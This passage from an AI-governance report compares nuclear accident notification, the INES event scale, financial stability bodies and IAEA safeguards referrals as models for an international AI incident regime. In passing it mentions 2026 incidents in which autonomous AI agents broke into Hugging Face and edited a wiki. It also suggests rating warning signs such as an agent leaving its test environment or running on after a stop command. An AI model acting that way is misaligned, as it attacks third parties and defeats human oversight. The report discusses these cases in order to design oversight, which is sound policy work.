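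His most unusual request, which concerned AI developers, was for governments to support the safe release and deployment of models "on a global basis", according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). He also warned that G20 countries lacked systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, Reuters reported in *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). A sector body had found that the cause of a risk lay outside its field and had referred the risk to governments.

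The letter reached the right level of government but perhaps the wrong ministries. Finance ministers can fund stronger defences and press banks to prepare, but few have authority over AI developers. They also had no duty to reply. The FSB promised only to look at steps "within its mandate and expertise". If the G20 had a duty to act or explain, ministers would at least have had to state who in their governments was responsible for model releases.

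In October the FSB issued its final practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, written about the earlier draft, points out that although the practices are voluntary, supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet existing legal duties. A bank that ignores them could then have trouble with its national supervisor. Much of the FSB's influence depends in this way on supervisors who already have legal power over banks.

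Voluntary guidance is also far quicker to correct than a treaty. The draft told firms to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", but PYMNTS reports that the FSB dropped this advice within about three months. In the final text, the FSB explains that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

### What would carry over to AI

Soft duties work in finance partly because authorities share data. When a national supervisor tells the ESRB that a risk does not affect its banks, the ESRB can compare this claim with figures from other countries. In AI, developers hold most of the evidence, so a government's explanation for doing nothing would be much harder to check.

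Financial authorities also meet often, so a central bank governor who ignores a recommendation may have to defend that decision to the same colleagues a few months later, and may want their help on other matters. Some officials hold roles at several levels. The president of the ECB chairs the ESRB, and the ECB is a member of the FSB. AI officials have fewer such links. Government AI institutes have had an international network since 2024, but it works mainly on testing methods, and the UN's Global Dialogue meets only once a year.

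Finance's greatest advantage over AI governance is that central banks can act on a warning at once. The Swiss National Bank could lend Credit Suisse billions of francs within days. No AI authority has a comparable tool that works across borders, and a European Commission ban would apply only in the EU market.

Governments' interests also differ between finance and AI. A banking collapse in one large economy usually harms the others, so finance ministries have a strong reason to cooperate even with rivals. Some governments see advanced AI as a source of military and economic advantage. They may regard a request to restrict a model as an attempt to hold them back, and better data would not remove that suspicion.

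The FSB did not begin with all these advantages either. Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, started in 1999 with the G7 countries at its centre and had no formal system of peer review. The FSB replaced it in 2009, began peer reviews in 2010 and set up its regional groups in 2011. Supervisors learned from the 2008 crisis that they lacked basic data on the links between large banks, and they spent years collecting it. AI governance could grow in the same way, starting with a common format for incident reports and regular meetings among those who receive them.

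The comparison is limited because the FSB organised cooperation among authorities that could already inspect banks, demand records and lend money. Central bankers had also been meeting in Basel since 1930, and a committee of bank supervisors had met there since the 1970s. Most governments lack equivalent powers over AI developers, and the few countries where the leading developers are based would have to create or strengthen such powers before an AI stability board could rely on its members to act.

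## Notification of nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the rest of the world learned of it through Sweden. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 km away, detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. Staff first suspected their own reactor, but other Swedish stations were finding the same contamination, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening Soviet television confirmed the accident in a statement of a few sentences.

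In May 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international warning system. IAEA members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It entered into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

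### What the convention requires

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, as published by the Centre for International Law, sets three conditions for the duty to notify. The accident must involve a listed civil or military activity, such as a reactor "wherever located", a waste site or a shipment of nuclear fuel. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

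A government must therefore give warning before anything has escaped, if a release across its border is likely enough. Most AI reporting rules, by contrast, apply only after harm has occurred. But the convention sets no numerical threshold for "significance", and the government that has had the accident judges it first.

That government must send two messages. The first goes "forthwith" to the IAEA and to every state that may be physically affected, and gives the nature, time and location of the accident. The second follows "promptly" with what the government knows about the cause, the amount and type of radioactive material, the weather, measurements outside the plant and steps to protect the public. The government has to provide only the data it has at the time and must add to them as it learns more, so it cannot use an unfinished investigation to justify silence. Under a rule like this,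 OpenAI would have had to send Australia a short alert about the Medicare breach first and the details later.

The IAEA must immediately forward the first message to its members, the convention's parties and relevant international organisations. It provides the fuller information to any of them that asks. Recipients may use this information freely unless the sender supplied it in confidence. Each party must name a contact point available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list. Australia had no such contact point when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach.

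The convention does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Article 3 allows them to report other nuclear accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would do so for weapons. The convention also sets no penalty for failing to report. If two parties disagree about whether one of them should have given warning, they negotiate for up to a year, after which either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of both arbitration and the Court's jurisdiction when it joins.

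### How Euratom fits in

The EU's member states have a second notification system that is stricter in some respects. After Chernobyl, they had set different limits on contaminated food and given the public conflicting advice. In December 1987 they agreed to warn one another through the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE), which the European Commission runs under the Euratom treaty. Several neighbouring countries, including Switzerland, also take part.

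A government must send an ECURIE alert when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its population in a radiological emergency. This trigger is easier to verify than the convention's "radiological safety significance", because a government knows whether it has ordered people to stay indoors. The convention requires only the state responsible for the accident to notify others, but the ECURIE duty also applies to a government responding to abnormal radiation from elsewhere. A warning from a downwind country could therefore reach the rest of Europe even if the state with the damaged reactor did not report the accident.

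The Commission forwards each alert to all participating countries, which report back on their own measures and radiation readings. It also operates a platform that collects readings from thousands of automatic monitoring stations, so officials can check an alert against independent data.

Euratom joined the convention in its own right in 2006. Article 12 opens the convention to regional organisations whose members have given them authority over the subject. Such an organisation must declare how far its authority extends. Within those limits it has the same rights and duties as a state, but it gets no vote in addition to its members' votes. Euratom could also have to report an accident at its own facilities, since the Commission owns nuclear research facilities.

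The European Commission and the IAEA use compatible alert systems. The IAEA's channel for governments is the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The two bodies developed a common message format so that a national authority would not have to enter the same facts twice during an emergency. The legal duties remain separate, so a government that alerted only the Commission would still have to notify the IAEA.

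No other arrangement in nuclear safety or finance includes a regional body so fully in a global warning system. Article 12 would be the most useful part to copy for AI. The EU needs a member state to bring a matter to the Security Council, but under an AI treaty with a similar clause, the Commission could send and receive warnings in its own name. The African Union and ASEAN would find this harder, because their members have not given them comparable authority over AI.

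The regional system has also had embarrassing problems. In June 2008 Slovenia sent an ECURIE alert about a coolant leak at its Krško plant. No radioactive material escaped, but the Commission's announcement made headlines across Europe. Austria complained because a message Slovenia had sent it directly wrongly described the event as an exercise. The false alarm did little harm, but labelling a real release as an exercise would have been much worse.

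### A scale for explaining accidents to the public

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to help the public judge how worried to be about an event. Alerts inform officials of what has happened but don't serve this purpose. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009) gives the names of the scale's levels.

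| Level | Name | Example or typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Explosion of a waste tank at Mayak, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | Limited harm, or safeguards close to failure |
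| 2 | Incident | Minor harm, or a significant failure of safeguards |
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safeguards, no harm |
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance |

National officials assess each event's impact on three areas: people and the environment, radiological barriers and controls inside a facility, and "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should stop one fault from becoming an accident. For example, if a backup cooling pump is broken while the main pump works normally, nobody is hurt, but the plant has lost a layer of protection. The highest of the three results becomes the event's rating.

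Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below, so a level 5 event is roughly a hundred times as severe as a level 3 event.

The IAEA's web page *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against using the scale's ratings to trigger emergency action or to compare the safety of plants, companies or countries. According to *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014), ratings should stay out of emergency decisions mainly because officials rate events after the fact but have to protect people beforehand. Governments voluntarily rate events on their own territory. The scale excludes military events, sabotage and other malicious acts.

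### Fukushima's changing rating

The Fukushima accident in Japan showed why emergency decisions should be separate from severity ratings. A tsunami struck the plant on 11 March 2011. By the evening of 12 March, the government had ordered everyone within 20 km to leave, while the nuclear regulator had provisionally rated the accident at level 4, "local consequences". The regulator raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. If the evacuation had depended on the rating, it would have come too late.

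A rise from 4 to 7 implies an accident a thousand times as severe, but the accident itself had not worsened that much in that month. Most of the radioactive material escaped in March. The regulator had at first rated the reactors separately, and it needed weeks to estimate the total release. France's nuclear safety authority had rated the accident at level 6 as early as 15 March, so the public had two conflicting official ratings for almost four weeks.

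Fukushima's final rating was level 7, the same as Chernobyl's, because the scale goes no higher, although Fukushima released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, calculated that Fukushima would need a score of 10.6 to fit the trend line through its data on past events. It also found that some events rated level 3 belonged at level 2. It discusses a continuous alternative, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, which has no upper limit. A continuous number is more accurate, but newspaper readers may understand "major accident" better than "7.5".

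After Fukushima, the IAEA's members agreed to review how they used the scale, and the 2014 guidance added advice for severe accidents that are still developing. The lesson for AI is to label early ratings as provisional and publish the evidence behind them. For example, a rating issued on the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in would have described an intrusion by an unknown attacker.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

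In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across most of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal found in spent nuclear fuel. No government had reported an accident. The stations found hardly any of the other substances that a damaged reactor would release, so the ruthenium probably came from a plant that handled spent fuel or radioactive medical sources. French and German experts compared the readings with wind patterns and traced the release to the southern Urals in Russia.

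Mayak, a large reprocessing complex, is in that region. In November Russia's weather service published readings from a nearby station that were almost a thousand times the previous month's level. Mayak's operators denied any accident, and a Russian inquiry suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, although the IAEA knew of no satellite that matched this explanation. In 2019 about 70 scientists who had pooled more than 1,300 measurements concluded that Mayak was the most likely source, which Russia has never accepted.

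Other governments established from measurements what had escaped, roughly how much, when and from where, but the convention gave them no way to make Russia admit the release. It also did not clearly oblige Russia to report it. The levels in other countries were harmless, so Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state, even if people within a few kilometres of the source had needed protection. ECURIE's duty to notify did not apply, because no European government had to protect its population. The scale relies on governments to rate their own events, so the cloud has no official rating.

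A treaty on AI incidents could fail in the same way if it let the developer's home government decide whether an incident mattered abroad. Letting affected states demand an answer based on their own evidence could reduce this danger. The convention's Article 6 comes close to this by requiring a government to respond promptly to an affected state's questions, but only once that government has accepted that an accident happened.

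### Proposals for an AI event scale

Several organisations have suggested something like the nuclear scale for AI, usually without much detail. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) cites the scale as a precedent for getting countries to classify AI risks consistently, but proposes no levels or criteria. It also proposes that a risk's classification determine who discusses it, with technical experts handling routine risks and senior government leaders possibly handling the gravest. The IAEA advises against using nuclear ratings this way. Using AI ratings to arrange meetings might be reasonable, but waiting for an agreed rating before warning anyone would be a mistake, which Japan avoided at Fukushima.

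The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a version of this scale in which 5 means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or an infrastructure collapse that leaves several countries without power. An attack using the power-grid model could score 5 for infrastructure even if few people died.

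The nuclear scale can use the highest of its three results because its designers tried to make each level mean about the same in every area. AI scales lack this equivalence. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explicitly does not claim that levels in different categories are equivalent, so a 4 for privacy may matter more or less than a 4 for property damage. Gomez and colleagues rely on such an equivalence when they escalate any incident that scores 4 in a single category.

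Averaging the scores is also unsafe. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT data, treats them as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The data also separate direct harm, indirect harm and harm that assessors have inferred. Official ratings should do the same, because readers could otherwise mistake inferred harm for confirmed harm.

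*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes six levels with steps that grow larger as the harm increases. It sets the top of each level by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it:

$$HSL(n) = \operatorname{Round}\left(\prod_{k=8}^{n+7} \operatorname{Fibonacci}(k)\right)$$

HSL stands for "harm severity level" and n is the level. The eighth Fibonacci number is 21, so before rounding the formula gives 21 for level 1, 714 (21 × 34) for level 2 and 39,270 (714 × 55) for level 3. Level 4 ends at about 3.5 million, level 5 at about 503 million and level 6 at about 117 billion. If these figures are deaths, the level 6 figure is far more than the number of people alive, so the top level would have to be open-ended.

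The wide steps suit events that nobody can measure precisely, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten often still falls within the right level. But an incident that killed 30 people would share a level with one that killed 700, and a government would respond to them very differently. The two scales also differ at the top. A little over a million deaths would be the highest of five levels on the survey's scale, but only the fourth of six on this one.

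All these scales measure harm, so they omit the most useful part of the nuclear scale, which is its rating of weakened safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face did only modest damage, but it was far more serious as a failure of control.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) shows how regulators in other fields handle warning signs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to report many events that never came close to causing harm. In 2024, for example, a Connecticut plant reported that a secondary containment, a structure meant to hold back leaks, had not worked for eight hours. US rules on biological research likewise require reports of any escape of an organism from containment, even a spill that could not have made anyone ill. An official can check whether a containment failed or an organism escaped without estimating how much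 harm might have followed.

An AI scale could include similar facts, such as an agent getting out of its test environment or continuing to run after a command to stop. It would also have to cover attacks and theft, which the nuclear scale leaves out. Even then, like the eight gates, it would not cover the power-grid model before an attack.

Deciding who assigns the rating would be harder than it is for nuclear accidents. A reactor is in one country, but the Medicare breach had an American developer and an Australian victim. The developer and its home government would have the best access to evidence, but also a reason to rate the incident low. The victim's government might rate it high. Both governments could publish provisional ratings, and an independent body could settle any difference.

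That body might also keep the records. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international organisation to oversee incident reporting and standards for containing AI that can carry out cyberattacks. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the organisation would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. An agreed scale would help define "significant". Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, did not sign and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. Even if he is right, a registry would be useful, since nuclear engineers also learn from faults with ordinary causes.

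### What outsiders can measure about an AI incident

In both 1986 and 2017, radiation reached instruments that the responsible government did not control. AI incidents leave traces abroad only in some cases.

| Event | Who could notice from outside | What they would probably not know |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another organisation | The victim, from its own records | Whose agents they were |
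| Agents post on public websites | Anyone who studies the site | What else the agents did |
| A released model gives dangerous help | Researchers who test it | Whether anyone has used the help |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Usually nobody | That it happened |
| A developer loses control of a model on its own servers | Nobody | That it happened |

The 2026 incidents were mostly of the first two kinds. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Independent researchers counted the agents' edits on DseWiki. These detections most closely resemble the Forsmark alarm, but there was nothing like the wind data that pointed to the Soviet Union. An agent can work through rented servers in several countries, and a victim may be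 unable to tell whether a person or a program was in control. The DseWiki edits were easier to trace because the agents named OpenAI.

The last two events in the table are among those that Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately. They are also the hardest for outsiders to detect, so a regional body depends almost entirely on the developer or a whistleblower to report them.

Some definitions make the gap worse. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several, including one from a repository of AI incidents and controversies that covers an event only if it "becomes public". Under that definition, the Medicare breach did not count as an incident for three months, until it became public. The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition that includes alleged harm and near misses, whether or not they are widely known.

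Even good counts of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count means little without the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences or how many deepfakes people make. If reported incidents doubled in a year, systems might be failing more often, or companies might be using them more or reporting more honestly. This problem does not arise with radiation monitoring stations, which measure the radiation in the air directly.

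Many critics reject nuclear comparisons altogether because of such differences. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and lists the objection that AI is digital and hard to detect. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Here, the comparison suggests that an AI convention could borrow the nuclear one's deadlines and contact points but would need a substitute for the monitoring stations.

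Developers' own records are the obvious substitute, if outsiders can inspect them. Competitors could also watch one another. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends the example of the American nuclear companies, which set up a safety institute nine months after Three Mile Island because the accident at one plant had damaged them all. Engineers at a rival laboratory might recognise a warning sign that a government inspector would miss. But a laboratory might hesitate to show its failures to a competitor, and companies that share bad news in private may prefer not to disclose it more widely.

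Governments could also improve their ability to detect AI incidents without relying on developers' reports. Article 8 of the convention requires the IAEA, on request, to study how to set up radiation monitoring in a country that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the treaty. An equivalent for AI could help countries without specialists to recognise AI agents in their networks, for example by running decoy servers that have no legitimate visitors. If several decoys were attacked in the same way on the same day, that would be good evidence of a common source. A regional body would then have a reason to question the likely developers before any of them had reported a problem, although the attacks would not show which developer was responsible.

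## Referral of nuclear safeguards breaches to the Security Council

The IAEA uses inspections and record checks, called safeguards, to verify that a state has not used civil nuclear material for weapons. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, it must report that state to the UN Security Council, even if the state objects. The report accuses the state of wrongdoing, unlike a warning under the 1986 convention, which a government gives about its own accident. It is a referral because the board has few penalties of its own and the Council has to decide what happens next.

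Nearly every country has accepted such obligations through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under safeguards.

### How a case reaches the Council

Article XII.C of the Statute, the treaty that founded the IAEA, sets out four steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
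2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit.
3. If the board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it "forthwith".
4. The board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the board can cut off technical assistance and ask for nuclear supplies back, though this is little threat to a country that receives neither. The board decides by a simple majority and no member has a veto, so a permanent member of the Security Council cannot block a referral by voting against it.

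Each step is compulsory, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process as clear and automatic in theory. In practice the board can delay it, because the duty to report begins only when the board makes a finding of noncompliance, and Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets no deadline for reporting after that. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the board can take the last steps one after another or all at once.

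The board must also decide what counts as non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, is surprised that the term still has no accepted definition. He argues that it means a material breach, one serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. The clearest example is diversion, the use of nuclear material for weapons, but inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb. The standard safeguards agreement therefore allows the board to report a state if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Before reporting a state, the board must give it every reasonable opportunity to reassure the board.

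According to Carlson, the board cannot treat every unexplained gap as diversion, but a state's refusal to cooperate is itself enough for a finding. A state therefore cannot avoid referral by locking inspectors out and then pointing to the lack of proof.

The board has still been inconsistent. It considered undeclared nuclear work in South Korea in 2004 and in Egypt between 2005 and 2008 very serious, yet found neither country non-compliant. Carlson points to poor training and weak national regulators in both cases. That may be the full explanation, but both countries were close partners of the United States. The standard is so vague that it is hard to show politics played no part.

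The board can report a breach to the Council for information, without asking for penalties. It did this with Romania, which disclosed in 1992 that its former communist government had secretly separated plutonium, and with Libya, which admitted to a weapons programme in December 2003. A government might be more willing to admit a failure at one of its AI developers if it could expect similar treatment.

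### Euratom and ABACC

Two regional inspectorates work alongside the IAEA. One is Euratom, whose inspectors are employed by the European Commission and check civil nuclear material throughout the EU. The Commission can also penalise companies directly. In 1990 it placed a German fuel manufacturer under administration for four months because the company had mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States.

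IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) records how seven European states and Euratom first accepted IAEA safeguards together. Plant operators send their accounts to Euratom, which forwards them to the IAEA. The two inspectorates often visit sites together and share equipment, but the IAEA must take some of its own measurements and reach its own conclusion. During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union had objected that relying on Euratom alone would mean Europeans inspecting themselves.

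If Euratom believes that more than a set amount of nuclear material may be missing, it must send the IAEA a special report without delay. Euratom has no right to take the case to the Security Council, because only the IAEA's board can find a breach and report it to the Council.

The other inspectorate is the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries created in July 1991 after years of nuclear rivalry. Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities, and they have carried out more than 2,500 inspections.

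According to a United Nations document, ABACC has international legal personality and can make agreements in its own name. It did so in December 1991, when it signed the Quadripartite Agreement with Brazil, Argentina and the IAEA (*1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). Under this agreement the IAEA applies full safeguards in both countries. The IAEA would also refer any case of non-compliance to the Security Council, according to the American nuclear security organisation NTI. ABACC attends the IAEA's board meetings as an observer, so it can follow a case there but cannot vote on it. If Brazil or Argentina seriously breached their bilateral treaty, the other government could suspend it and notify the UN Secretary-General, but ABACC does not have that right.

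A regional AI body could copy this division of work. The AI Office would test a model and send its findings to a global body, which would repeat the important tests before accusing anyone. The second check would matter because the US government might suspect the AI Office of being too harsh on American companies, whereas in the nuclear case other governments suspected that Euratom would be too lenient with its own members.

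However, the nuclear precedent has never been fully tested. Carlson lists six states that the IAEA had reported by 2022 (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), and none of them was under a regional inspectorate at the time.

### How long the referrals took

The delays in the table begin only when the board made its finding. The investigations before that often took years.

| State | Board finds non-compliance | Board decides to report it | Delay | First Council resolution after the report | Delay |
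|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | 1 April 1993 | None | 11 May 1993 | 40 days |
| Iran | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 133 days | 31 July 2006 | 177 days |
| Syria | 9 June 2011 | 9 June 2011 | None | None | – |
| Iran again | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | 454 days | None at the meeting of 27 October 2026 | – |

North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated a little plutonium once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The Security Council passed a resolution, with China abstaining, that asked North Korea to reconsider and comply but imposed no penalty.

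North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, but left in 2003. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, more than 13 years after the referral and after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

The board acted more slowly on Iran, but the Council eventually did more. An opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant in August 2002, and inspectors soon documented other breaches. The board put off a finding while France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated with Tehran. It made one in September 2005 but did not set a date for reporting it to the Council. Iran resumed sensitive work in January 2006, and the board reported Iran to the Council the following month. The Council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed its first sanctions on 23 December, 322 days after the report.

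Russia and China abstained on the finding but voted for the report 133 days later. The Council could not have imposed sanctions without their agreement, so the delay was not entirely wasted. A regional AI body might likewise gain more from a later referral with broad support than from an immediate one, if it can safely wait.

The referral did not settle the facts quickly either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the IAEA delivered its final assessment of Iran's suspected weapons work in December 2015, almost ten years after the board's report.

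Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and Syria levelled the site before inspectors could see it. The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council, but Russia and China voted against. Russia argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten the peace. The Council discussed the case in private that July and adopted nothing.

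A government could also make Russia's argument if its developer had shut down a dangerous model after an incident. The argument would not address the reason for the report if the developer had kept the weights or could train the same model again.

### Iran since June 2025

The board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026, citing a later board resolution). The finding followed a long inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month.

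The IAEA kept the Council informed throughout. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported the military operation to both the board and the Council on 13 June. In November 2025 the board asked him to send the Council his reports on Iran too, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) went to both bodies in June 2026. The IAEA could notify the Council within a day, but the referral took 454 days.

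On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The 35th member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions, according to the Los Angeles Times's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the resolution cited findings from both June 2025 and June 2026, which may be why the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives only the later date. The resolution imposed no sanctions and supported a diplomatic settlement.

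The Council met on the referral 48 days later. Russia and China voted against the discussion but could not veto it, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi told members that the IAEA still could not verify about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that many saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. Iran still rejected unlimited inspections on 19 November, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

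Iran says that American and Israeli attacks have made safe access impossible, and that blaming it for the gap reverses cause and effect. This argument has some force for the damaged sites. But Carlson explains that under the standard safeguards agreement, a state that cannot admit inspectors safely must promptly arrange another way for the IAEA to do its work. Grossi also told the Council that Iran had withheld access to unattacked sites other than the Bushehr power plant. Even so, one sponsor of the resolution had bombed the facilities that inspectors wanted to see, which made it easier for other governments to dismiss the referral as political.

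When the Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it agreed that its earlier sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in 2025, and no permanent member could stop it with a veto. Kitsell (2025), speaking for those three countries and the United States in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, told the board that six resolutions were back in force. Iran disputes that their return was lawful.

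Sanctions also need monitoring, and the usual veto rules applied to extending it. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend UN monitoring, although 11 members supported it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The General Assembly could not overturn the veto but debated it on 1 October (Global Issues, 2026, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*).

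### What an AI referral would need

The IAEA could accuse North Korea, Iran and Syria of breaches because each had agreed by treaty to accept safeguards. No comparable treaty binds the home government in the power-grid case. The AI Act binds companies, and a foreign government does not break it by leaving a dangerous model online. The AI Office could show that the model was dangerous, but it would have no breach by that government to report.

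States would also need to agree on what counts as a breach, which would be harder for AI than for nuclear material because AI evaluators have no unit like the kilogram. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, yet its board still disagrees about when missing or undeclared material amounts to non-compliance.

A treaty could partly avoid this difficulty by borrowing the nuclear rule on failed verification. Governments would promise to let outside evaluators test certain models. Refusing would itself be a breach, so the AI Office or a global inspectorate would not have to prove what an untested model could do. But governments would first have to trust the inspectors with commercial and military secrets, and the United States and China have little reason yet to trust the same inspectorate.

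Access also requires staff. Grossi told the Council that in 2025 IAEA inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at more than 1,400 facilities and at other locations, and had drawn conclusions for 179 states. Their experience was of little use at Iranian sites they could not enter.

Even with an obligation, a standard and access, the outcome of a referral depends on the Council. It responded to North Korea within weeks because no permanent member objected strongly enough to veto a mild resolution, but it took no action on Syria. In an AI case, the state that a regional body most needed to report might well have a veto. The NPT has largely avoided that problem because it requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, none of which has a permanent seat.

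### The debate on an "IAEA for AI"

In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president proposed an AI institution that Støre compared to the IAEA, Anews reported. Hatz found that the works she reviewed also often used the IAEA as a model, but most of them stressed its limits.

A safeguards agreement covers all civil nuclear material under a state's control, and companies own many of the plants that inspectors visit. The government makes the commitment and uses its own law to make companies comply. Although governments controlled nuclear technology from the start and private companies lead AI development, the same arrangement could work for AI developers. However, a company can move a model abroad far more easily than a reactor.

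Nuclear inspectors can detect stolen uranium by comparing a plant's records with the material physically there. A similar check would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be in place.

Several researchers in Hatz's review worry that a process like the IAEA's would be too slow for AI, and the agency's history supports this concern. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme. The IAEA's board did not approve a model agreement with wider inspection rights until 1997, and states could choose whether to accept it. AI developers may release several generations of models in a six-year period like that one.

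Critics also point out that governments do not agree on what danger AI poses, whereas Hiroshima had made clear what a nuclear weapon could do. Without similar agreement about AI, states cannot define the violations inspectors should look for. Boudreaux, a researcher Hatz discusses, argues that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers saw a benefit in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He considers a similar bargain on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

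Supporters can reply that a new institution need not copy the whole IAEA. Some works in Hatz's review propose combining selected IAEA functions, such as setting standards or research on safety, with ideas from other organisations. Others propose limiting agreements to a few well-defined military capabilities that states want to restrict and can verify. Baker, whom Hatz also cites, thinks verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on advanced computer chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make.

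Counting chips would give inspectors something concrete to check, but Hatz also describes its limits. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find than uranium. A chip count would also reveal little about a model that had already been trained and released. Counting chips would suit an agreement on who may train the largest models better than a case like the power-grid model, which already exists.

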